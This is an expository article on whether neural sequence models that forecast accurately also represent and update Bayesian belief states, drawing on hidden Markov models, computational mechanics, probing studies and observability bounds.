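# Accurate prediction and correct belief updating in neural sequence models

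## Hidden states, beliefs and prediction error

A sequence model reads observations one at a time and, after each, gives a probability distribution over the next one. The best-known sequence models are the language models behind chatbots, whose observations are tokens (words or pieces of words). When researchers know exactly how the data were produced, they can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of new evidence, to calculate the best possible forecast at every step. They can then score a trained network by how far its forecasts are from the best possible ones. A small distance means that the network's forecasts are good, but it is less clear whether the network internally holds the same probabilities as an ideal observer and revises them in the same way, or reaches similar forecasts by a different method.

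A case from cognitive science shows how close two routes can run. Yu and Cohen, in *Sequential effects*, modelled a laboratory task in which each stimulus either repeats the previous one or differs from it. Their model assumes that the chance of a repetition carries over from one trial to the next with probability α, and otherwise jumps to a fresh random value. The exact Bayesian predictor for such a world keeps a whole distribution over the current chance of a repetition. After each trial it reweights that distribution by how well each value explains the outcome, then blends in a share of the original distribution to allow for a jump. Its rival keeps a single number, the latest forecast P, and replaces it by

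P(new) = ½(1 − α) + ⅓αx + ⅔αP

where x is 1 after a repetition and 0 after an alternation. At α = 0.77, the value that Yu and Cohen inferred from human data, the two sets of forecasts nearly coincide, though the match gets worse as α approaches 1. The one-number rule holds no distribution over the hidden chance and never applies Bayes' rule. Nobody could easily tell the two predictors apart from their forecasts alone.

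The difference can still matter when conditions change. Radillo, Veliz-Cuba and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of normative and approximate evidence accumulation on the dynamic clicks task*, studied a listener who hears clicks in both ears and must say which side is currently faster, while the faster side switches at random. A simple linear rule, tuned to particular click rates, is almost as accurate as the exact rule. When they calculated accuracy at higher click rates without retuning the linear rule, it was 5% less accurate than the exact one.

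### The hidden process and the belief state

The standard setting for these questions is the hidden Markov model (HMM), a process with unseen states that change at random and emit the symbols or numbers we observe. *Hidden Markov models for stochastic thermodynamics* (Bechhoefer, 2015) gives the example of a protein that flips between a folded and an unfolded shape. An experimenter cannot see the shape, only the light scattered by a bead attached to the protein. A folded protein sometimes gives a reading typical of an unfolded one.

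Two matrices specify an HMM with K hidden states. The transition matrix T has entries T(i, j), the probability that a process in state i moves to state j at the next step. The emission matrix E has entries E(j, x), the probability that state j emits the symbol x. The next state depends only on the present state, and each symbol depends only on the state that emits it. But as Bechhoefer points out, the symbols on their own need not form a Markov process, so symbols from far back can still carry information about the next one.

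An observer who sees only the symbols usually cannot tell which state the process is in. The observer can at best have a belief state, also called the posterior, which is the probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far. It consists of K probabilities b(1), …, b(K) that add up to one, so K − 1 numbers specify it, however long the sequence. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) describes it as the sufficient statistic for an optimal predictor, which means that once the observer has the belief state, the raw history adds no further information about the future.

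The Bayesian filter is the exact rule that turns the old belief and a new observation into the new belief. It has two steps. The mixing step passes the old belief through the transition matrix, to allow for a change of state since the last observation:

m(j) = Σᵢ b(i) T(i, j)

The reweighting step multiplies each entry by the likelihood, the probability with which that state would have emitted the observed symbol x, and rescales the result so that it adds up to one:

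b(new)(j) = m(j) E(j, x) / Z, with Z = Σₖ m(k) E(k, x)

The divisor Z is also the probability that the filter assigned to x before x arrived. Forecasting the next symbol and preparing for the next update therefore share most of their computation.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) use a notation that attaches each symbol to a transition between states rather than to a state. Each symbol x has a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. To update a belief after seeing x, an observer writes it as a row vector, multiplies it by T⁽ˣ⁾ and divides the result by the sum of its entries. The observer can do this at every step, or multiply the starting belief by the matrices for the whole sequence in order and divide once at the end. Both methods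 give the same posterior.

### An example with two states

A process has two hidden states, 1 and 2, and two symbols, A and B. At each step the state switches with probability 0.1. State 1 emits A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and state 2 does the reverse. Before any observation, each state has probability 0.5.

The first symbol is A. Reweighting gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for state 1 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for state 2. Dividing by their sum, 0.50, gives a belief of 0.80 in state 1. Because the process may then switch, the belief that state 1 will emit the next symbol is 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the second symbol is also A, the weights are 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.592 and 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052, and the belief in state 1 rises to 0.592 / 0.644, or about 0.92. Accounting for another possible switch lowers it to about 0.84, so the predicted probability that the third symbol is A is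 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.2, or about 0.70.

In this process, the forecast probability of A is always 0.26 plus 0.48 times the belief in state 1. An observer who is 92% sure of state 1 is therefore only 70% sure that the next symbol will be A. Complete certainty about state 1 would raise the forecast only to 0.74, and any error in the belief causes an error about half as large in the forecast.

The belief never reaches certainty either. On a long run of As it levels off at about 0.96, because each mixing step then lowers it by as much as the next A raises it. Bechhoefer shows the same effect in a noisier version of the process, where the switch probability is 0.2 and the symbol is misleading 30% of the time. There, confidence levels off at about 0.85.

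### Logits and a rival update rule

Neural networks rarely work with probabilities directly. Their last layer usually produces logits, which are log-probabilities up to a common constant, and the softmax function turns them back into probabilities:

softmax(z)(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σₖ exp(z(k))

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because its effect cancels in the fraction, so only the differences between logits matter. *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three states and logits (2, 0, −2), which produce probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Halving the logits keeps the ranking but lowers the confidence, giving 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Moving from (10, 0, −10) to (6, 0, −6) is a larger change, but it leaves more than 99% of the probability on the same state. Softmax is therefore sensitive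 to the logits when they are close together, but barely so when one is much larger than the rest.

With two states a single difference remains, the log-odds h = log(b(1)/b(2)). Reweighting then turns into addition. In the example each A adds log 4, about 1.39, and each B subtracts it. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, wrote the exact filter in this form, as a function of the old log-odds plus the new evidence. That function is the mixing step, and for a switch probability q Wen and colleagues write it as

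F(h) = 2 artanh((1 − 2q) tanh(h/2))

For q = 0.1, the function maps 1.39 to 1.05, the log-odds of 0.74, which matches the calculation above. When h is near zero, the function multiplies it by about 0.8. For large h, the output levels off below log 9, about 2.20, because no belief can exceed 0.9 just after a possible switch.

A simpler rule replaces the curve with a straight line, multiplying h by 0.7 at every step. This is a leaky accumulator, which adds up evidence while losing a fixed fraction of the total at each step. Glaze and colleagues compared the exact filter with rules of this kind at the same switch probability of 0.1, tuning the leak to the strength of the evidence. The table compares the exact filter with the leaky rule in the two-state example, showing beliefs just after the last symbol and forecasts for the next one.

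| Symbols so far | Belief in state 1, exact | Belief in state 1, leaky | Forecast of A, exact | Forecast of A, leaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.644 | 0.635 |
| A A | 0.919 | 0.913 | 0.701 | 0.703 |
| A A B | 0.559 | 0.565 | 0.528 | 0.528 |
| twenty As, then B | 0.629 | 0.864 | 0.562 | 0.671 |

The two rules give nearly the same results for three symbols. After the long run their results differ widely, because confidence under the leaky rule has grown well past the exact ceiling and a single B lowers it too little.

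### Measuring prediction error

The usual score for a probabilistic forecast is log loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the symbol that then appeared. Even a perfect predictor pays some log loss on a random process. After two As in the example, the exact filter pays 0.61 nats on average for the next symbol (a nat is the unit that goes with the natural logarithm). What matters for judging a model is the excess over that floor, and its expected value is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, from the ideal distribution P to the model's distribution Q:

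KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it is asymmetric. If the ideal probability of an event is 0.5 and the model gives it 0.99, the KL from ideal to model is 1.61 nats, but swapping the two gives 0.64. The convention here puts the ideal distribution first, which heavily penalizes a model for unwarranted confidence. Predictive KL is the general name for this quantity, whatever the two distributions describe.

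The KL can compare distributions over the next observation or posteriors over the hidden states, and the two values can differ considerably. In the last row of the table, the KL from the exact filter to the leaky rule is about 0.026 nats for the next symbol and about 0.084 nats for the hidden state about to emit it. The next-observation KL is never the larger of the two when both predictors use the correct emission probabilities, because passing two distributions through the same noisy channel cannot increase the KL between them. If two hidden states emit every symbol with the same probabilities, the next-observation KL does not depend on how a model divides its belief between them. The term "predictive KL" can therefore be ambiguous. Wen and colleagues use it for posteriors over hidden states, whereas training on next-token prediction reduces the KL on the next observation.

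A score also depends on which sequences it covers. An average over typical sequences weights each by its probability, so it can be low even if the model makes large errors on rare inputs. In the example, fewer than one sequence in a thousand begins with twenty As, and after just two As the next-observation KL between the rules is about 0.00001 nats. But KL has no upper limit, so an unlikely sequence can still account for most of the average if the model is confident enough and wrong. Wen and colleagues have to address this explicitly in their proofs. A maximum over all sequences instead measures the worst case, regardless of how often it occurs.

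### How networks carry the past

The Bayesian filter keeps a belief and revises it. Some network designs have the same outward shape. A recurrent network carries a state vector of fixed size, and *When Less Memory Helps* (2026) writes the general form as

s(t) = F(s(t−1), x(t)), y(t) = G(s(t), x(t))

The function F computes the new state from the old state and the latest input, and G produces the output. The exact Bayesian observer is itself a recurrent model, with the belief as the state s and the filter as F. The belief is small enough to fit in the state, since it takes only K − 1 numbers. But training adjusts F only to produce good outputs, and other choices of F may also do this.

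State-space models such as Mamba belong to the same family. At each step, one operator transforms the old state and another controls how the new input enters it. *Priming* (2026) describes the state as a fading memory that stays the same size however long the text becomes, but loses information along the way.

Transformers, the design behind most large language models, store the past in a cache that grows with the text, rather than compressing it in this way. For every earlier position, each layer stores two vectors in the cache, a key and a value. To process the current position, the layer forms a third vector, the query, and compares it with all the stored keys. A softmax turns the comparison scores into weights, and the layer takes the weighted average of the values. The output of this operation, called attention, goes into the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer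 reads from and adds to. *When Less Memory Helps* notes that a transformer fits the recurrent formula only if the whole cache counts as its state. Some recent models combine the two families by alternating recurrent layers with attention layers. *Transformer-FSQ* (2026) cites Nemotron-H and Kimi K3 as examples.

A transformer can access the whole history, so it can compute the posterior afresh at each position instead of carrying a belief forward. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) calls these routes "one-swoop" and sequential updating, and tries to distinguish them by blocking parts of the attention in a language model fine-tuned to make Bayesian recommendations. Accuracy measured against the Bayesian answer fell by 28% when each new recommendation could draw only on the feedback just before it, as the sequential route would allow,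 and by 16% when the final recommendation could draw on all the earlier options and feedback. The smaller drop favours the one-swoop route, but only relative to the sequential one, because both restrictions reduced accuracy.

### Four claims about a good predictor

A claim that a network "does Bayesian inference" can mean any of four things:

- Outputs right: the model's forecasts match those of the Bayesian filter, either on average or on every sequence.
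- Belief represented: a simple calculation, usually a linear one, recovers the belief state from the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs.
- Update rule right: when an observation arrives, the model's internal state changes in the way the Bayesian filter prescribes.
- Belief used: the outputs depend on the represented belief, so that altering it inside the network alters the forecasts as a changed belief should.

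None of these is another wording of the next, because a model can satisfy each one and still fail the one that follows it.

Correct outputs do not necessarily show what a model represents. For example, a process from Shai and colleagues repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and the result of a coin flip, in that order. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 0 then 1 knows that the coin flip comes next. One who sees 1 then 0 knows only that the flip happened either just now or one step earlier. These beliefs lead to different predictions about later symbols, but both give 0 and 1 equal probability as the next symbol. A correct forecast at that step therefore does not reveal whether the model distinguishes the two beliefs.

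Finding a belief state in a model's activations also doesn't show how the model computed it. Shai and colleagues found belief states in the residual stream of small trained transformers, but these states would be just as clear in a transformer that recomputes the posterior from its cache at every position as in one that revises an earlier belief. Update rules can also differ greatly while their outputs agree. Wen and colleagues prove that a filter's updates can move arbitrarily far from the Bayesian updates while its predictive KL, measured on posteriors, goes to zero.

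A network could run a perfect filter in one part of its state but not use it for prediction, because its output layer reads from another part. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, splits excess log loss into a part due to information the representation has lost and a part due to errors the prediction head, the final part of the network, makes in using the information that remains. Measurements of the belief state can also mislead. In a small transformer trained on an artificial three-state process, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted an ordinary linear regression that recovered the belief state from the activations almost perfectly, but the directions it relied on had hardly any effect on the network's output.

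## What perfect prediction forces a model to represent, and what it leaves open

A single forecast reveals little about what a model represents. But some networks must represent the belief state in some form if they forecast perfectly at every step of every sequence. This guarantee is the best theoretical argument that good prediction implies correct beliefs.

A model's expected log loss, also called cross-entropy, exceeds the minimum by the KL divergence from the true distribution of the next symbol to the model's forecast, so only a model that forecasts the true distribution reaches the minimum. When an HMM produces the data, that distribution is the forecast of the Bayesian filter, which averages over hidden states with the correct posterior weights, even though hidden states do not appear in the loss function.

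### Causal states

In 1989 James Crutchfield and Karl Young laid the foundations of computational mechanics, a theory of what an optimal predictor must remember. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if every future sequence, of any length, has the same probability after either past. A series of fair coin flips has one causal state, because no past changes the odds. The process that repeats 0, 1 and a coin flip has three, one for each position in the cycle, since a long past almost always reveals the position.

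Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, prove that a predictor which forecasts the whole future as well as the complete past allows must keep apart any two pasts from different causal states. The proof compares causal states with any rival way of sorting pasts into states:

1. Sorting pasts into states can only lose information, so no rival leaves less uncertainty about the next L symbols than the full past does. Causal states reach this minimum, because all the pasts in one causal state share the same distribution of futures.
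2. Suppose that a rival state merges pasts from two causal states. Its best forecast is then a weighted average of two different distributions.
3. The entropy of an average of different distributions is higher than the average of their entropies. For some L, the merged state therefore leaves more uncertainty than necessary.
4. A rival that reaches the minimum for every L never merges such pasts, except perhaps pasts whose total probability is zero.

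For example, suppose two pasts are equally common, and the next symbol is A with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. A predictor that distinguishes them has an average loss of 0.33 nats on the next symbol, compared with 0.69 nats for one that merges them and so can only forecast 0.5.

The state of any perfect predictor therefore determines the causal state. Causal states are also minimal, in that no set of states that predicts as well needs less memory, measured by the entropy of the current state. Any set that predicts as well with the same amount of memory groups pasts in the same way, except for pasts of probability zero. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes the causal states as the coarsest partition of pasts that gives optimal predictions.

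In an HMM the belief state determines the probabilities of all futures, so two pasts with the same belief always share a causal state. The reverse holds if different beliefs always give different probabilities for the future. In the earlier two-state example, the predicted probability of A is 0.26 plus 0.48 times the believed probability of state 1, so every change in the belief changes the prediction. A perfect predictor of that process must therefore have an internal state from which an observer could calculate the exact posterior.

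### From all futures to the next symbol

Language models are mostly trained to predict the next token, whereas the theorem concerns the whole future. Shai and colleagues explain why this mismatch may matter less than it seems. Two pasts can give the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts once more context has arrived. A model that has discarded the distinction between those pasts by then will predict later tokens less accurately.

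For a recurrent network, which carries forward only its state, this reasoning amounts to a proof. Suppose two pasts have different futures but leave the network in the same state. Take the shortest string of symbols that is more likely after one past than after the other. Without its last symbol, the string is equally likely after both, so the correct forecasts for the last symbol must differ. If the network reads all but the last symbol after each past, it reaches the same state both times and makes the same forecast, which must be wrong in at least one case. A recurrent network that predicts the next symbol perfectly must therefore have different states for different causal states.

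The proof does not carry over to transformers, which can attend to earlier positions. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and hypothesize that the residual stream at each position contains, across its layers, the information needed to predict the whole future.

### Coordinates and update rules

The theorem determines which pasts a perfect predictor must distinguish, but not how it encodes the difference. In a two-state process, a network could store the probability b of one state, its cube or its log-odds. Each determines the other two, so they carry the same information, but a linear probe would recover b more accurately from some than from others.

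*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that even linear changes of coordinates can alter how a representation looks without altering what the network does. If the activations at some layer are multiplied by an invertible matrix and the next layer undoes the change, the network computes the same function, but the spread of its activations can take almost any shape. Li and colleagues shrank one component of the belief to a tenth of its size in trained networks and compensated at the readout. The component's share of the activation variance changed twenty- to a hundredfold, but an ordinary linear probe recovered it as well as before. Probes that penalize large weights are less robust. In another test, which shrank a component to 3% of its size, an ordinary regression still explained 95% of the component's variance, while a penalized one explained only 14%.

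The representation also does not have to be linear. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that makes perfect forecasts for a process that emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or (1 if the bits differ, 0 if they match), but its activations do not represent the belief state linearly. The theorem therefore does not predict the linear belief representations found in some networks trained in the usual way, which are an empirical finding about training.

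The last layer is a partial exception. Most language models score each token by taking the dot product of a final vector, the embedding, and the token's own vector, and then apply softmax. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates a known result that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities on every input, and one model's vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map turns one model's embeddings into the other's. But these embeddings are tied to the next-token logits, which may contain less information than the belief.

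Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models' predictions must match exactly, not just closely, to guarantee that a linear map relates their embeddings. They construct pairs of models whose embeddings no linear map can match, although the KL divergence between their outputs is arbitrarily small. The two models arrange the token vectors in a different order, and as these vectors grow longer, both models become almost certain of the same answer. Because the construction relies on near-certain predictions, it doesn't apply directly to a noisy process, where even the best forecast is uncertain. The researchers also found dissimilar representations in image classifiers with similar accuracy.

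The theorem also leaves the update rule partly open. The current causal state and the next symbol always determine the next causal state, but *Computational Mechanics* has no such result for rival states that predict equally well. For fair coin flips, for instance, a predictor could sort pasts by the flip five steps back. This doesn't hurt its predictions, since past flips don't help predict the next one. But its next state depends on the flip four steps back, which neither the present state nor the new flip reveals. A transformer could look up that flip, while a recurrent network would have to store more than the present state.

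If a model predicts the whole future perfectly from its internal state, that state determines the causal state at each step, and these causal states follow the Bayesian update. The rest of the internal state can change in any way. When prediction is only nearly perfect, even the part that concerns beliefs can be wrong, as Wen and colleagues show with diverging updates.

### Different generators, different posteriors

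To call a change in a machine's state a Bayesian update, an observer needs a map that assigns a belief to each state. Under the consistency requirement in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), updating the machine and then reading off its belief must give the same result as reading off the belief first and then applying the Bayesian filter. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) notes that the same machine can have many interpretations that meet this requirement. In the extreme case where the hidden process has only one state, the belief always assigns that state probability 1, so every machine meets the requirement. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) concludes that the choice of map belongs to the observer, not the system.

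Perfect prediction also leaves open which hidden process generated the data. *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (2026) defines two HMMs as output equivalent if they give the same probability to every finite string of symbols. No amount of data can distinguish two such HMMs, but their posteriors can differ. *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (2013) points out that a process generated by one HMM can also come from another with more states.

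In the two-state example, we can divide state 1 into "new", for a process that has just arrived from state 2, and "old", for one that was already there. Both emit A with probability 0.8 and switch to state 2 with probability 0.1, so the distribution over symbol sequences doesn't change. After two As, the original filter gives state 1 a probability of 0.919. The filter for the three-state version divides this into 0.894 for "old" and 0.025 for "new". The division has no effect on future symbols, so a network can predict perfectly without representing it. A researcher who assumed the three-state generator and found no trace of the division would wrongly conclude that the network's beliefs were incomplete.

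Using the HMM with the fewest states often solves this problem, but not always. *Generic identification of binary-valued hidden Markov processes* (2011) shows that, apart from a thin set of exceptional cases, HMMs with d states that generate the same process differ only in the names of their states, which gives d! versions. The exceptions are not hard to construct. *Learning Parametric-Output HMMs with Two Aliased States* (2015) studies minimal HMMs in which two states emit symbols with the same probabilities. If every transition between states is possible, such an HMM has infinitely many equivalents of the same kind.

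Shai and colleagues address the difficulty by starting with the futures instead of the hidden states. Every process has a canonical description in terms of the probabilities of future sequences given each past, and they expect networks to learn the geometry of this description. When two equivalent HMMs both have the fewest dimensions possible for a linear description, an invertible linear map turns the beliefs of one into those of the other. If a linear probe can recover one set of beliefs, it can recover the other equally well, so its success is no reason to call either set the network's own.

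### Quantum and post-quantum descriptions

For some processes, the most compact description is not an HMM at all. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, use a broader class of models with the same basic formula. A starting vector η and one matrix per symbol give the probability of a string:

Pr(x₁ … xₙ) = η T⁽ˣ¹⁾ ⋯ T⁽ˣⁿ⁾ **1**

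where **1** is a column of ones in the case of an HMM. In an HMM all the entries are probabilities. In the broader class they may be negative, provided that no string ends up with a negative probability. To update the vector after a symbol, one multiplies it by that symbol's matrix and rescales the result, as in the Bayesian filter. The vector still determines the probabilities of all futures, but it need not be a probability distribution over hidden states.

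Simplex, the research group of Riechers and Shai, explains the difference in terms of states of complete certainty. An HMM with K hidden states is in exactly one of them at a time, so a belief can be completely certain in only K ways, and every other belief is a mixture of these. A qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, has a continuous range of such states, which form the surface of a ball. "Post-quantum" descriptions allow sets of states with other shapes. Some processes that a single qubit can generate would need an HMM with infinitely many states, and some processes with a small post-quantum description have no finite quantum one.

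Riechers and colleagues trained ordinary transformers and recurrent networks on sequences of symbols from three processes. The smallest description is a three-state HMM for Mess3, one qubit for the four-symbol Bloch Walk process, and a three-dimensional post-quantum model for the Moon process. The networks and data were entirely classical. They then fitted a linear map from the activations to the exact belief vectors of the smallest description, and checked whether it preserved the angles between beliefs. It did so almost perfectly for all three processes, with R² (the share of variance explained) between 0.99 and 1.00. When they instead fitted the beliefs of a classical model that uses only the last three symbols, R² was 0.42 to 0.56 for Bloch Walk and 0.36 for Moon.

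This comparison rules out only one fairly crude classical description, and an HMM with many more states could approximate the same processes better. But Bloch Walk and Moon have no finite set of hidden states over which a network could hold the exact posterior. A researcher who looked only for a distribution over hidden states would have no correct target, even though the networks represented the predictive information almost exactly.

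### What the next symbol does not reveal

The theorem concerns futures of all lengths. If two pasts agree on the next L symbols and differ only afterwards, a predictor that merges them does just as well up to L, and *Computational Mechanics* points out that it needs less memory. With L equal to 1, the merged information is what Li and colleagues call the next-token-invisible component. In an HMM it consists of the changes d in the belief about the next emitting state that satisfy

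Σⱼ d(j) E(j, x) = 0 for every symbol x

and still affect later symbols.

A simple example is a process that emits bits in blocks of three, where the first two bits are random and the third copies the first. After the first bit, the correct forecast for the second is 50/50 whether the first was 0 or 1. But the first bit determines the third, so a recurrent network has to keep it in its state while it processes the second. If the network loses it, its best forecast for the third bit is 50/50, which gives a loss of 0.69 nats on that bit in every block, compared with zero for a perfect predictor.

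A transformer can instead use attention to fetch the first bit from the cache when it forecasts the third. Its final-layer vector at the first position, which produces the forecast of the second bit, can therefore be the same whether the first bit is 0 or 1, without any loss of accuracy, as long as the cache contains that information somewhere.

An invisible component can also be necessary for the update itself. Li and colleagues give an example with two hidden bits, c and f, whose exclusive-or is the visible symbol. Suppose f is known and c is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The next symbol is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the value of f. But if the symbol turns out to be 0, c must equal f, so an observer who had kept only the probabilities for c could not work out its value. A recurrent network would therefore have to include f in its state. In Li and colleagues' experiments,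 networks usually kept representing such components after further training on rewards that did not depend on them.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) examines whether transformers prepare information for later tokens. It distinguishes "pre-caching", in which a model computes something now because it will be useful at later positions, from "breadcrumbs", in which the features useful for predicting the next token happen to be useful later as well. A transformer learned to pre-cache on an artificial task. On natural language, breadcrumbs explained the results better, especially in smaller models, though pre-caching became more important with scale.

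### The Belief State Transformer

Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) formalize the looking-up argument in *The Belief State Transformer*. They define a belief state as any vector from which one can sample the rest of the sequence with the correct probabilities. They prove that a perfect next-token predictor need not have a belief state at the input to its output head, the last part of the network.

Their counterexample has only two sequences, ACA and BCB, which are equally likely. The next token after either A or B is always C, so the model can use the same vector for both. After the C, it reads the whole prefix again and produces different vectors for AC and BC, so it predicts the last token correctly. All its forecasts are perfect, but the vector after the first token contains no information about how the sequence will end. A recurrent network could not do this, because if its states after A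 and B were identical, they would still be identical after it read C.

A model that perfectly forecasts several tokens ahead may still not represent how those tokens are related if it forecasts each one separately. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the four sequences DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. After D, the next two tokens match, and after S they differ. In both cases, each token taken alone is equally likely to be A or B. A model can therefore use the same vector after D and S and still forecast each position perfectly, even though that vector doesn't encode whether the two tokens will match.

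These theorems prove that such predictors exist, not that training produces them. They also concern only the input to the output head. The token A is still in the cache, and earlier layers may represent it too. Hu and colleagues write that this input "fails to capture the belief state", but their theorem shows only that it can fail.

Their architecture adds a second encoder, which reads the end of the sequence backwards. From the encoded beginning and the encoded ending, the model has to predict both the token after the beginning and the token before the ending. If it does this perfectly for every beginning and ending, the encoding of the beginning is a belief state. This is because the model can then generate the rest of the sequence backwards. It starts with an empty ending, samples the last token, adds it to the ending, samples the token before it, and continues until the gap closes. Every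 step uses the same encoding of the beginning, so that encoding must contain all the information the past gives about the future. In the ACA and BCB example, the model has to predict the last token directly from A or B, and can no longer use the same vector for both.

Hu and colleagues tested the design on star graphs, in which several paths lead out from a central node and the model must choose the one that reaches a given goal. Standard transformers chose the right path no more often than chance, while the new model solved all three types of graph. But the standard transformers were far from perfect predictors, since they got the first step of the path wrong. Their failure came from training, so it does not show what an ideal next-token predictor would represent.

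*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a transformer to predict its own next hidden state, with the same aim. If the current hidden state and the next token together determine the next hidden state, then the hidden states behave like those of a recurrent network, and the proof for recurrent networks applies to them.

### When observations carry little information

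Even if every part of the belief affects the forecast of the next symbol, the effect may be tiny. Suppose state 1 emits A with probability 0.51 and state 2 emits it with probability 0.49. The forecast of A is then 0.49 plus 0.02 times the belief in state 1. Recovering the belief from the forecast requires dividing by 0.02, which multiplies any error in the forecast by 50.

Suppose the exact filter gives state 1 a probability of 0.5 and a model gives it 0.85. Their predicted probabilities that the next symbol is A are 0.500 and 0.507. The next-symbol KL between them is about 0.0001 nats, which most researchers would consider nearly perfect. The KL between the two posteriors is about 0.34 nats, roughly 3,400 times as large. With emission probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the same next-symbol KL would allow a belief error of only about 0.035.

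The general condition behind these numbers is observability. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, take it from earlier work on hidden Markov models and use it to study planning with noisy observations. An HMM is γ-observable if, for any two beliefs b and b′ about the state that emits the next symbol,

‖Eᵀb − Eᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

where Eᵀb is the forecast that follows from b, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. Passing two distributions through a noisy channel can never move them further apart. Observability requires that the channel not push them too close together either, and *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) accordingly calls it a "reverse data processing condition".

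Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, supplies the link to KL. It limits how far apart two distributions can be when the KL between them is small:

‖P − Q‖₁ ≤ √(2 KL(P ‖ Q))

Put together, the two inequalities limit the belief error:

‖b − b′‖₁ ≤ √(2 KL) / γ

where the KL compares next-symbol forecasts. With two states, the difference in the probability of state 1 is half the left-hand side, which gives the following limits.

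| Probability of A in states 1 and 2 | γ | Largest belief error at a KL of 0.0001 | Largest belief error at a KL of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.35 | no limit |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.035 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.012 | 0.12 |

The average KL over many histories limits the average belief error in the same way, though individual errors on rare histories can be larger. The bound assumes that the model computes its forecast from some belief using the correct emission probabilities. A network that forecasts another way may have no such belief to measure.

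When observations are weak, a model can even score well without tracking anything. In the 0.51 and 0.49 process, each symbol carries little evidence about the state. If the states switch with probability 0.1, that evidence also becomes outdated quickly, so the exact belief about the next emitting state always stays between 0.46 and 0.54. A model that ignores its input and always forecasts 0.5 then has a next-symbol KL of at most about 0.0000013 nats.

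Observability also determines how quickly a wrong starting belief is guaranteed to fade under the exact filter. Golowich and colleagues prove that if an observer starts from a uniform belief instead of the correct one, the expected distance between the two posteriors after t steps is at most (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ times the number of states. For two states, this bound falls below 0.01 after 39 steps when γ is 0.6, and after about 33 million steps when γ is 0.02. The actual error may shrink much faster, and the theorem does not cover models that use a different update rule.

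γ can be zero even when every pair of states emits symbols with different probabilities. Suppose that three states emit A with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Certainty about the middle state gives a forecast of 0.5, and so does an even split between the outer two. γ is therefore zero, because these beliefs give the same forecast despite being as far apart as beliefs can be. γ is also zero whenever there are more hidden states than symbols, which is why *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) replaces the one-step condition in such cases with one on the joint probabilities of several successive observations. In the process that copies the first bit of each block, for example, the two possible values of that bit give identical forecasts for the next symbol, but no pair of symbols that can follow a 0 can also follow a 1.

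## Why approximate belief updates often predict well

In many processes, a filter with a slightly wrong update rule still has a belief that reflects the evidence after thousands of observations, mainly because old errors fade while new ones arrive. The filter makes an error at every step and carries it into the next, so without this fading the errors could add up until the belief had little to do with the evidence.

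### Errors fade as the hidden state changes

*Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 1998) presents a method for monitoring systems with many interacting parts, such as freeway traffic. A belief about n yes-or-no variables takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, which is too many to store for a large system. The method runs the exact Bayesian filter for one step, replaces the result with a simpler belief that treats groups of variables as independent, and starts the next step from that simpler belief.

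The mixing step limits how far the simplified belief can drift from the exact one. Take the two-state process that switches with probability 0.1. We can describe it equally well as a process that, with probability 0.2, discards its state and picks a new one by tossing a fair coin, and otherwise stays where it is. After a coin toss the old state no longer matters, and neither does any error in a belief about it. Boyen and Koller call the size of this guaranteed overlap the minimal mixing rate:

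r = min over i, i′ of Σⱼ min(T(i, j), T(i′, j))

For two states with a switch probability q of at most one half, r is 2q. The mixing step multiplies the KL from the exact belief to the approximate one by at most 1 − r. The proof splits each transition into two stages. In the first, the process moves with probability r to a special state that is the same under both beliefs, which leaves exactly 1 − r of the original KL. In the second, the process completes its move, which cannot increase the KL.

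The reweighting step can increase the error for a particular symbol, but not on average over the symbols that the process emits. Both beliefs use the same emission probabilities, so the KL between them before the symbol arrives equals the KL between their forecasts of the symbol plus the average KL between the beliefs after it. The average belief error therefore falls by exactly the KL between the forecasts, which means that observations correct an error only to the extent that it affects the forecast.

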